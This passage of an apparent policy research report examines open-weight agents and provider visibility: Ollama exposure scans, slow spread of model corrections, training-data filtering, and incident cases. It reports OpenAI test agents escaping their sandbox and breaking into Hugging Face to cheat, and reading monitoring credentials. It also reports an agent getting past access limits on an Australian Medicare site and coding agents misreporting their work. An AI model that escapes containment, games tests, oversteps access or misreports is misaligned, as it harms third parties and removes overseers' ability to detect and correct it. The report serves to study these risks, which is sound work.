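One successful copy also wouldn't ensure long-term survival if owners kept finding and removing copies. Each copy would have to create, on average, at least one working successor before its removal. Suppose a copy lasts ten days and tries to copy itself once a day. If 5% of attempts succeed, it leaves an average of half a successor and the copies eventually die out, while at 15% it leaves one and a half and their number tends to grow. A self-copying test should therefore measure how reliably copying works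 and how defenders respond, as well as whether it ever succeeds.

Open-weight agents have been weakest at staying reliable over a long series of actions, though they are improving. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 completed none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack but failed to complete the remaining steps. GLM-5.3, released about two months after GLM-5.2, completed three scenarios.

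## What internet scans and download records show about deployed and outdated models

Researchers mostly test recent models, but many operators run older and smaller ones. The best public evidence of what they run comes from internet scans for exposed copies of Ollama. These scans mainly find small, compressed models, many from families that already have successors. They miss any machine that keeps Ollama's default setting, which accepts connections only from the machine itself.

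### From 175,000 hosts to 1,500 answers

SentinelLABS and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days in 2025 and found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries. A host is a machine that answers at a public internet address. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

A single-day count better shows how many hosts are available at once. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, but about half looked like honeypots, decoy machines that security teams set up to attract attackers. More than half of the 21,100 were on one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of those offered at least 49 services to the internet. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host offered more than 26. Censys therefore excluded hosts with more than 45 services as likely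 honeypots, then sent the rest two harmless questions about their purpose and instructions.

| What the researchers counted | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Appeared at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Appeared more than 100 times in 293 days | about 23,000 |
| Appeared on one day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Appeared that day and did not look like honeypots | 10,600 |
| Answered at least one of the two questions | 1,500 |

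The last figure may be too low, because some hosts may have timed out. The first is probably too high as a count of real machines, because SentinelLABS doesn't mention removing honeypots, and a home computer whose internet address changes can appear as several hosts. So far fewer models were open to strangers at any one moment than the usually quoted figure of 175,000.

### Small models and advertised tools

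The exposed models are mostly small. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was between 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 26% of hosts. 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations it observed, and 16-bit formats made up 19%. In Censys' one-day count, about 87% of the running models took up 10 GB or less, and about 1% took up more than 50 GB.

We would expect this from the memory limits of ordinary hardware, although convenience probably contributes too, since Ollama usually downloads a 4-bit file unless the user asks for another. The lag of four to seven months in the controlled tests applies to the best models that anyone can download, while the typical exposed host runs something much weaker.

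Over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling. This label shows that the host's model can write a tool call, such as the command to run the calendar program's tests. A scaffold still has to carry out the command, and the scan doesn't detect whether the host has one. A host that runs Llama 3.1 just for chat gets the same label. SentinelLABS interprets the most common combination of labels, text generation plus tools, as a sign of systems connected to other software, which goes beyond the evidence.

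The share of exposed hosts that are part of a working agent could therefore be far below 48%. The most likely candidates are about 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models each, on average, but even these might only serve a chatbot.

SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, with standard instructions telling the model to drop its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read only the instructions that hosts exposed.

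### What the scans leave out

An exposed host may be a mistake or a choice. An operator might open Ollama to the internet to reach it from a phone or share it with colleagues, without realising that anyone else can reach it too. Censys notes that many hosting companies publish tutorials for setting up a language model on their servers, and the exposed hosts are concentrated at several of those companies.

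Exposed hosts are a poor sample of local models in general, because a rented server normally has a public address, while a home computer usually sits behind a router that blocks incoming connections. By one of SentinelLABS' classifications, the largest cloud companies account for 32% of the hosts. Those hosts are rented, so an agent that uses one isn't fully local.

SentinelLABS' figures for home connections depend on how it classifies the networks. Telecom networks, which include home internet providers, account for 56% of hosts in one classification, but telecom and residential networks account for 32% in another. Between 16% and 19% of the labels are missing.

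The scans also cover only Ollama, so they miss models run in llama.cpp or vLLM. Most importantly, they miss agents that work offline and agents that use the web but whose runner is private. The data therefore leave out carefully operated agents, whether they sort medical files or write scam emails.

The count of 175,108 includes chatbots, decoys and rented servers, and it leaves out every local agent with a properly configured runner, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of fully local agents.

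### How long do old models stay in use?

Meta's Llama came first in SentinelLABS' ranking of model families, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. The order was the same whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or the days on which each host appeared. They also say the rankings stayed stable as the number of hosts grew.

Alibaba released Qwen2 and Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024. Gemma 3 followed in March 2025 and Qwen3 in April, before most of the scanning took place. The older families still ranked second and third over the whole period. A host running Gemma 2 in December 2025 would have been using a model about 18 months old that was already behind the best closed models when it was released.

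However, the family names can make a model look older than it is. Ollama's label for Qwen2 also covers Qwen2.5, from September 2024, and some of the small models DeepSeek made by retraining Qwen and Llama models and released in January 2025. In Censys' test, the three most common answers from models that called themselves DeepSeek-R1 made up 12.5% of all replies to the question about instructions. Some hosts counted as Qwen2 or Llama are therefore probably running these newer models.

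A model on a host's list isn't necessarily in use. An operator may have switched to Gemma 3 without deleting Gemma 2. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year, so operators seem to add models faster than they delete them. SentinelLABS found that home machines tend to list more models than other hosts but are less likely to be running one.

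Download records help show how quickly people adopt a new model. CAISI compared models' Hugging Face downloads one month after each was released. Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking was the newest of the three, but at about a trillion parameters it was too large for nearly everyone to run at home, whereas the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on an ordinary computer.

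A new open-weight model can raise the best available score without changing what most people use. Download counts are only a rough guide to use, because one company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, while an automated system may download the same file every day. Hugging Face's counts also leave out downloads from Ollama's own library.

Neither internet scans nor download records directly measure how long people keep a model. Download counts show when copies were made, but not when people stopped using them. To measure that, researchers would need to follow the same hosts over time and record how many replaced a model after its successor came out. Until someone does, we can conclude from the scans only that older model families were still very common months after better ones became available. We don't know how many people relied on them.

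### Security updates for runners and weights

Old models are a safety concern mainly because nobody can fix them remotely. The fix for a flaw depends on whether it is in the software that runs the model or in the model's weights.

If a malformed request makes a runner reveal another user's conversation, the runner's developers can fix the code and publish an update, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Some runners download updates automatically, as Ollama's app does on Mac and Windows.

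If the flaw is that the model too readily obeys instructions hidden on web pages, no single line of code causes it. The behaviour comes from the model's billions of weights together, so the developer has to train the model further and publish new weights. Every operator then has to hear about the new version, decide to install it, and download it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of such a correction. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Moonshot says that on its own stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company published the new weights on Hugging Face. This release did not make existing copies of K3 any more accurate.

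An operator who wants the improvement has to download another 1.4 terabytes, even in the compressed format, which takes about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second. IT之家 reports that Moonshot also replaced some of the model's attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another, with a more efficient kind. The operator may therefore also need a newer runner.

Operators who have customised a model have more reason to stay with the old version. An adapter trained for K3 may not work properly with K3.1 Pro's different weights, so they would have to retest and perhaps retrain it.

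Many people also download copies that someone else has fine-tuned or quantized. A correction to the original model reaches them only if everyone in between passes it on. For example, one person might fine-tune a model, another might quantize the result, and an operator might download it. If each has a 70% chance of adopting a corrected version when it becomes available, the correction reaches the operator about 34% of the time (0.7³). The fine-tuned copy may keep the flaw under a name that doesn't mention the original model.

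The exposed hosts mostly ran models from a few families, and 48% had models in the same 4-bit format, Q4_K_M. SentinelLABS warns that a weakness in how such models process certain text could affect a large share of the hosts at once. An attacker who found such a weakness could exploit it for as long as people kept the old files.

A provider can retire a faulty hosted model on a date it chooses, and after that no one can use the old version, though customers' software may break. The developer of an open-weight model can recommend an upgrade, delete its own download page or stop supporting the old version, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep using it, including criminals who want the flawed version.

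### The advantages of a frozen version

Experiments are easier to check and repeat with a model that nobody can change. A researcher can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, so that others can confirm they have exactly the same weights. Users of a closed model can't check this and have to trust that the provider hasn't altered it. Repeating an experiment also requires the same runner, precision, settings and scaffold, all of which a local operator can save.

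An update can also make an agent worse at a particular job, even if the new model scores higher on public benchmarks. Operators avoid that risk by keeping the old version.

The experiments with scaffolds showed that an agent can improve even when its model's weights are frozen. An operator may therefore be able to fix a specific flaw locally, for example with better error messages, without waiting for the model's developer.

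A model that fails a dangerous task in pre-release safety tests may later be able to complete it with a scaffold that someone builds after release. The developer of a closed model can respond by adding a restriction, but the developer of an open-weight model has to leave some margin in the original assessment because it can't correct a mistake later.

### Filtering the training data

Safeguards for a downloaded model have to be in the weights before release. Refusal training is one such safeguard, but people with the weights can often reverse it, and it may be weak to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping testers develop exploits.

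Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns the skill. Moonshot did this to some extent for K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cybersecurity material scattered through its reinforcement learning environments and the data for mid-training, a stage after the broad initial training. It kept the general coding tasks.

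Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It may also have been responding to regulation, since China had proposed export controls the week before on AI tools that generate malware or search for software vulnerabilities.

The company measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without them. The table combines figures from IT之家 and Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

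| Model | Success on Moonshot's internal exploit test |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without filtering, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. Filtering reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or only about a sixth. Anyone who upgrades from K3 still gets a model that is much better at exploiting software.

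The test may understate the effect, though, because it allowed repeated attempts, which hide part of a loss in ability. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an AI-assisted summary of Moonshot's announcement, that each model had three attempts per task. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the two scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%, a drop of about a fifth, compared with about a tenth in the reported scores.

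The cuts also put K3.1 Pro slightly below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the other open-weight models in the table, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. Maier adds that, according to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Such a limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a better model.

Moonshot's results on ExploitBench, a public test, are consistent with that claim. The company reports 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, 91% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But AISI and CAISI had measured K3 at 32% in July, so if the two sets of results are comparable, the score more than doubled from K3 to K3.1 Pro in about three months. Constantin notes that nobody had independently checked Moonshot's figures at launch, so any estimate of the filtering effect's size depends on the company's own reporting.

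The modest effect is not very surprising. Finding vulnerabilities takes many of the same skills as fixing bugs, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be excellent at programming. The company also built K3.1 Pro from K3, which had already learned something about exploits, and filtering later data doesn't remove that knowledge.

### How long a built-in safeguard lasts

Filtering may work better for knowledge that is easier to separate from everyday skills. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. When they then trained the models on such text to restore the missing knowledge, the models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after the initial training could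 withstand. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

This result is encouraging because a safeguard that survives retraining on 300 million tokens would stop many casual users. It doesn't show that the protection is permanent, since that is a tiny fraction of the data a language model normally trains on, and a well-funded group could use far more. Larger models might also relearn the material faster.

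The filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompt, such as text found by a search tool. For agents, this result matters more than the first, because they can look up information and add it to their context, whereas a chatbot without internet access has to rely on what its weights contain. Filtering therefore protects best against requests for information that is hard to find elsewhere.

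Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released, so it doesn't measure how much of the lost ability would return if someone retrained K3.1 Pro on cybersecurity data. OpenAI tested this question for gpt-oss-120b before release by retraining the model as a capable attacker might. It concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the level it classes as High risk in biology and cybersecurity. The test is a useful precedent, but its result depends on the training methods and scaffolds OpenAI had in 2025, and people can keep retraining the same weights with better ones.

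## What incident reports show about provider visibility

Provider visibility has helped companies stop deliberate misuse of hosted models, but it hasn't ensured that they notice misaligned agents quickly. In 2025, Anthropic discovered that a state-sponsored group was using Claude for espionage. But in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. OpenAI also took at least a month to learn that another of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

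The table compares these incidents with two cases that involved self-hosted open-weight models.

| Case | Who noticed first | How long it took | What they could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic | Unknown | The group's use of its Claude accounts |
| Hacking tool run on an exposed Ollama server, June 2026 | Sysdig, a security company | Same day | The tool's use of that one server |
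| PromptLock, August 2025 | ESET, a security company | Not applicable (a research prototype) | Nothing |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | At most a few days (nine days for OpenAI) | The agents' access, and later the model itself |
| OpenAI's agent enters a Medicare website, June 2026 | OpenAI | One to three months | Probably nothing |

### An espionage campaign on Claude

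Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

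The group pretended to be doing legitimate security work, and its individual requests looked reasonable. Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity lasted so long. A provider can notice a pattern like this because it sees many requests together, whereas a model's refusals can depend only on the current conversation.

In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the report doesn't show how long detection took.

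Banning the accounts couldn't undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to the victims' systems to other teams, who could have continued without Claude, so warning the victims may have mattered as much as the bans. The group could also have connected its attack software, which relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, to a different model.

Anthropic has since published many more cases. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a catalogue entry for the GTG-1002 report, also lists Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, with 37 labels of the same kind as GTG-1002. This suggests that a provider can detect a lot of misuse, but the share that Anthropic detects is unknown because nobody can count the campaigns it missed.

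### An exposed server and a research prototype

In June 2026, researchers at Sysdig got a similarly detailed view of an agent that used open-weight models. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that someone had connected an automated hacking tool to an Ollama server whose owner had left it open to the internet, like those in the scans described earlier. Sysdig recorded about eight and a half hours of activity starting on 12 June and another six and a half hours on 14 June.

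The tool sent its full instructions to the model with every request, and Sysdig could see what reached the server. The researchers could therefore follow the tool's development as the developer added stages and revised the instructions for existing ones. A month earlier, Sysdig had investigated an attack by an agent whose model ran elsewhere, and could see what the agent did but not the reasoning behind it.

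All the June targets were private practice systems. Clark says the tool's purpose is unclear and that it could have legitimate uses, although using someone else's server without permission is still illegal. The case is therefore good evidence of stolen computing power, but weak evidence that someone was preparing an attack.

Sysdig could observe this agent because its model ran on another person's machine, which also means the agent wasn't fully local. Three of the open-weight models the tool requested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. If the developer had run one of them at home against the same practice systems, Sysdig would not have seen any of the activity.

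The owner of an exposed server is unlikely to notice such activity. Clark points out that someone who left a server open by accident probably isn't monitoring its logs, and might see only an increase in computing load. Security researchers sometimes detect it. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes an attempt to use exposed AI systems against a real target. The company's sensors detected the attempt and blocked it before it was complete. But blocking one server doesn't disable the attacker's tool, which the attacker can connect to another server.

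PromptLock was a research prototype built at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, though it is sometimes cited as an example of criminals using a local model. In August 2025, ESET described it as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), after finding samples on a public site for checking suspicious files. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* reports that the researchers' work showed that language models can carry out complete ransomware attacks autonomously. PromptLock is therefore evidence that this kind of misuse is possible, but not that anyone has done it to a real victim.

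### How Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered the same attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and looked for the test's answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat. OpenAI hadn't intended any of this, so the agents were misaligned in the sense used here.

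Hugging Face discovered the attack with its monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out important security signals. The exact date is unclear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that it detected the attack "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection at about Saturday 11 July. On either account, Hugging Face noticed the attack within a few days. It then removed the intruder, fixed the flaws that had let it in and replaced the stolen credentials, without knowing whose agents it was dealing with.

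OpenAI did not initially know that it was the source of the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about a different break-in, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

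OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but needed information from the victim to understand what they had done. OpenAI might have taken even longer to work this out if the agents hadn't also attacked its own systems.

#### Earlier warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report show that the company could have acted sooner. Its staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack.

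| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission | The agents continued to use the service |
| 27 June | An alert led to agents that were probing the internal network during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
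| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaws, then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity by accounts linked to the shared service | OpenAI began stopping the test that day and identified its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July |

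Some OpenAI staff had already seen the behaviour, so the main failure in May and June was in how the company responded. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that the test would measure the models' full abilities, and its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the attack, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

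A delay of a few hours after an alert can matter. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. During that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the system meant to detect it, though OpenAI doesn't report that this happened.

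#### What OpenAI could do afterwards

OpenAI's control over the model was much more useful once the company understood the problem. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked the weights, although it found and shut down another version on 29 July. It also stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. Developers can't lock weights that others have already downloaded, or stop them from being trained or run.

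OpenAI's records also helped explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents seem to have looked for help mainly when they were stuck, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Reviews of past training also showed that the research model had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings, and that successful cheating had sometimes earned a reward.

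Hugging Face could reconstruct a lot about the attack without OpenAI's records, though mainly the agents' actions. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's account of recovering about 17,600 actions from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service. If the agents had deleted those logs, Hugging Face might have recovered much less.

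Outside reviewers depended on OpenAI for access. The company let the research groups METR and Redwood Research do an independent analysis but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but none of the three earlier warnings, so outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how it handled those warnings.

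OpenAI was both the provider and the operator of the agents in this case. An operator who runs an agent locally can also keep detailed logs and switch the agent off. The attack is therefore good evidence that keeping logs doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them, but weaker evidence about how well a provider can spot a misaligned agent run by one of its customers.

### The Medicare website

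OpenAI began a wider review for other incidents partly because of the Hugging Face attack. During that review, in August, it discovered that in June an agent had entered a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*).

An OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending when an Australian government site denied it access to some information. The agent got around the restriction, read files that weren't public and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials say the site holds combined statistics rather than individual medical records, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach. OpenAI found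 it by searching its own records, and Australia might never have learned of it otherwise.

But OpenAI was slow to share what it found. It notified the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the breach, by emailing a general inbox, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The agency that runs the website referred the matter to Australia's cybersecurity authorities five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages also showed delays within the government.

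By then, there was probably no agent activity left to interrupt, but the notification still allowed Australia to investigate the server and check other sites. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese initially warned that the agent might have affected three more websites. According to BOL News, officials said the agent's use of those sites involved only authorised access to public information.

Being able to search old records like this is an advantage of provider control, even when detection is slow. If hundreds of people had run the same agent locally, each would have had to keep logs and decide to search them.

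### A local model on the defenders' side

Hugging Face's response to the attack also shows how a local model can help a victim. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers, which required sending them large amounts of real attack data. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Agents built on the model analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, identify the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the credentials in it within the company.

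Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack as well as to analyze it. In its own account, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis and doesn't name the model that helped detect the intrusion.

The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can help prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He argues that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

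Both points fit the facts of this case. An open-weight model was useful to a technology company with skilled staff and powerful servers, but a hospital may have neither. Hosted providers could address the blocked requests by giving verified defenders access to less restricted models, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber, though defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

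### Why local incidents rarely appear in reports

None of the incidents described here involves a misaligned agent running fully locally. This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because they are much less likely to become public.

Before an incident can count as a case of local misalignment, someone has to notice it, work out that a local model was involved, establish that the operator didn't intend the harm, and publish the result. A provider that finds an incident in its own logs already knows which model and account were involved, but a victim usually doesn't. In its original disclosure, Hugging Face said it couldn't tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one.

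Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 incidents with hosted models and 100 with local ones. People notice 40 of the hosted incidents, identify the model in all of them, and publish 20. They notice 20 of the local incidents, identify the model as local in only two, and publish one. Readers would see 20 times as many hosted incidents even though both kinds were equally common. Differences in how often incidents are noticed and how often the model is identified can multiply into a much larger difference in what is published.

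The local cases that become public are also unusual. Sysdig's case became public because the developer used a server that Sysdig could observe, and ESET found PromptLock because samples were on a public site. An agent that deletes its operator's files on a home computer might leave no evidence elsewhere. The operator may have no reason to report it, or may assume an ordinary software fault caused the deletion.

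Provider reports have their own gaps. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude, so it is extrapolating when it says it believes GTG-1002 reflects patterns across other leading models. Companies also decide what to investigate and publish. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Some of this apparent surge may have come from companies looking harder for incidents, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach.

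A count of published incidents therefore can't show whether misaligned agents are more common on hosted or local models. Researchers could get a better estimate by recruiting local operators before anything goes wrong, asking them to keep logs, and checking every participant's logs for misbehaviour.

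## Whether provider visibility matters more for misuse or for misaligned agents

Published incidents are too patchy to show whether losing provider visibility does more harm through misuse or through misaligned agents, so the comparison depends mainly on who else could notice a problem and would want to stop it. Provider visibility is harder to replace for misuse because a malicious operator knows what the agent is doing and wants it to continue. The operator of a misaligned agent would want to stop it but may not notice anything wrong, so even a well-meaning operator can be a poor substitute for a provider, especially when the agent's failures are rare or mostly hurt other people.

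### Malicious operators don't report themselves

If a fraudster runs a romance scam on a closed model, the provider may be the only other party that can read the agent's instructions. If he runs the agent on his own computer, nobody else can read them. Each victim sees affectionate messages and perhaps a request for money, but nothing that leads to the other victims.

A malicious actor can choose a local model because no provider can observe its use. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that such an actor could bypass providers to avoid detection by the authorities.

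The programmer with the faulty calendar, by contrast, wants the repair to work, has every log, and can stop the agent whenever she likes. She also knows what she asked for, while a provider that sees an agent delete a folder has to guess whether the user wanted that.

Records of real coding sessions suggest that operators often notice when an agent does something wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. About 90% of them led to extra work for the developer or loss of trust, but no irreversible damage. Many of these agents probably used hosted models, but the developers caught the problems in their own sessions, and a local operator can do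 the same.

The study counts only the problems developers objected to, so it can't show how much they miss. In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming a success it hadn't achieved. An operator who reads only the agent's final message could easily miss such a failure.

Several organisations treat the loss of visibility mainly as a misuse problem. AISI lists detecting and disrupting misuse among the controls developers give up when they publish weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also put developers' loss of visibility under misuse. They leave out loss of control over AI systems because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse,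 but they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

That is a weak reason for ranking misuse above misalignment, because failures of local agents rarely become public. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, also has an interest in keeping the list of risks from open-weight models short.

Malicious operators can choose which model they use, which also limits how much provider visibility can do against misuse. Suppose a provider catches 40% of the malicious operators who use its hosted model. If 70 out of 100 malicious operators have moved to local models, the provider catches 12 of the 30 who remain. Better monitoring of the hosted model won't catch the 70 who left, and it may persuade a few more to leave.

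### Well-meaning operators can miss failures

Chan and colleagues also want visibility for reasons unrelated to crime. They point out that a malfunction may not be obvious to a user who lacks expertise in the task. This is probably common, because people often give an agent work they can't do themselves. A shop owner who can't read code will struggle to check a program an agent wrote, even with complete logs.

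Operators may also lack time. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues at CAISI held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The obstacles they describe include cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and systems that work faster than people can review. One participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Organisations face these obstacles even when they are trying to monitor their systems, and a person running an agent at home will usually have fewer resources. Providers face some of the same difficulties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

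Some operators have little reason to look. In the earlier example of an agent that harassed a subscription business's customers, the harassment reduced cancellations. An operator who checks only the number of cancellations sees an agent that works well. Operators have a strong incentive to notice failures that cost them money, and a much weaker one when somebody else bears the cost. (If the operator learns about the harassment and lets it continue, the case starts to look like misuse.)

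Other harms are visible only across many agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and hires job applicants. Its bias may be hard to identify within one company, and the worst effects may be apparent only in a comparison of many companies. A provider that serves many employers could in principle make that comparison, but no local operator could do it alone.

A provider can also correct a failure for all its users at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

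Nobody intended GPT-4o's behaviour, so the case supports the view that providers matter for misalignment too. But outsiders found the problem, and the provider's update had delivered it to every user. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of provider control than for the value of provider visibility.

### A failure in 1 of 100,000 runs

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 1 of every 100,000 runs, where a run is one task from start to finish. An operator who completes 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of encountering the failure (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰). She would need about 69,000 runs for a 50% chance, which would take nine and a half years at 20 runs a day. A provider that handles 10 million runs can expect 100 cases.

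| How often the agent fails | Chance that an operator encounters it in 1,000 runs | Expected cases in a provider's 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 100 |

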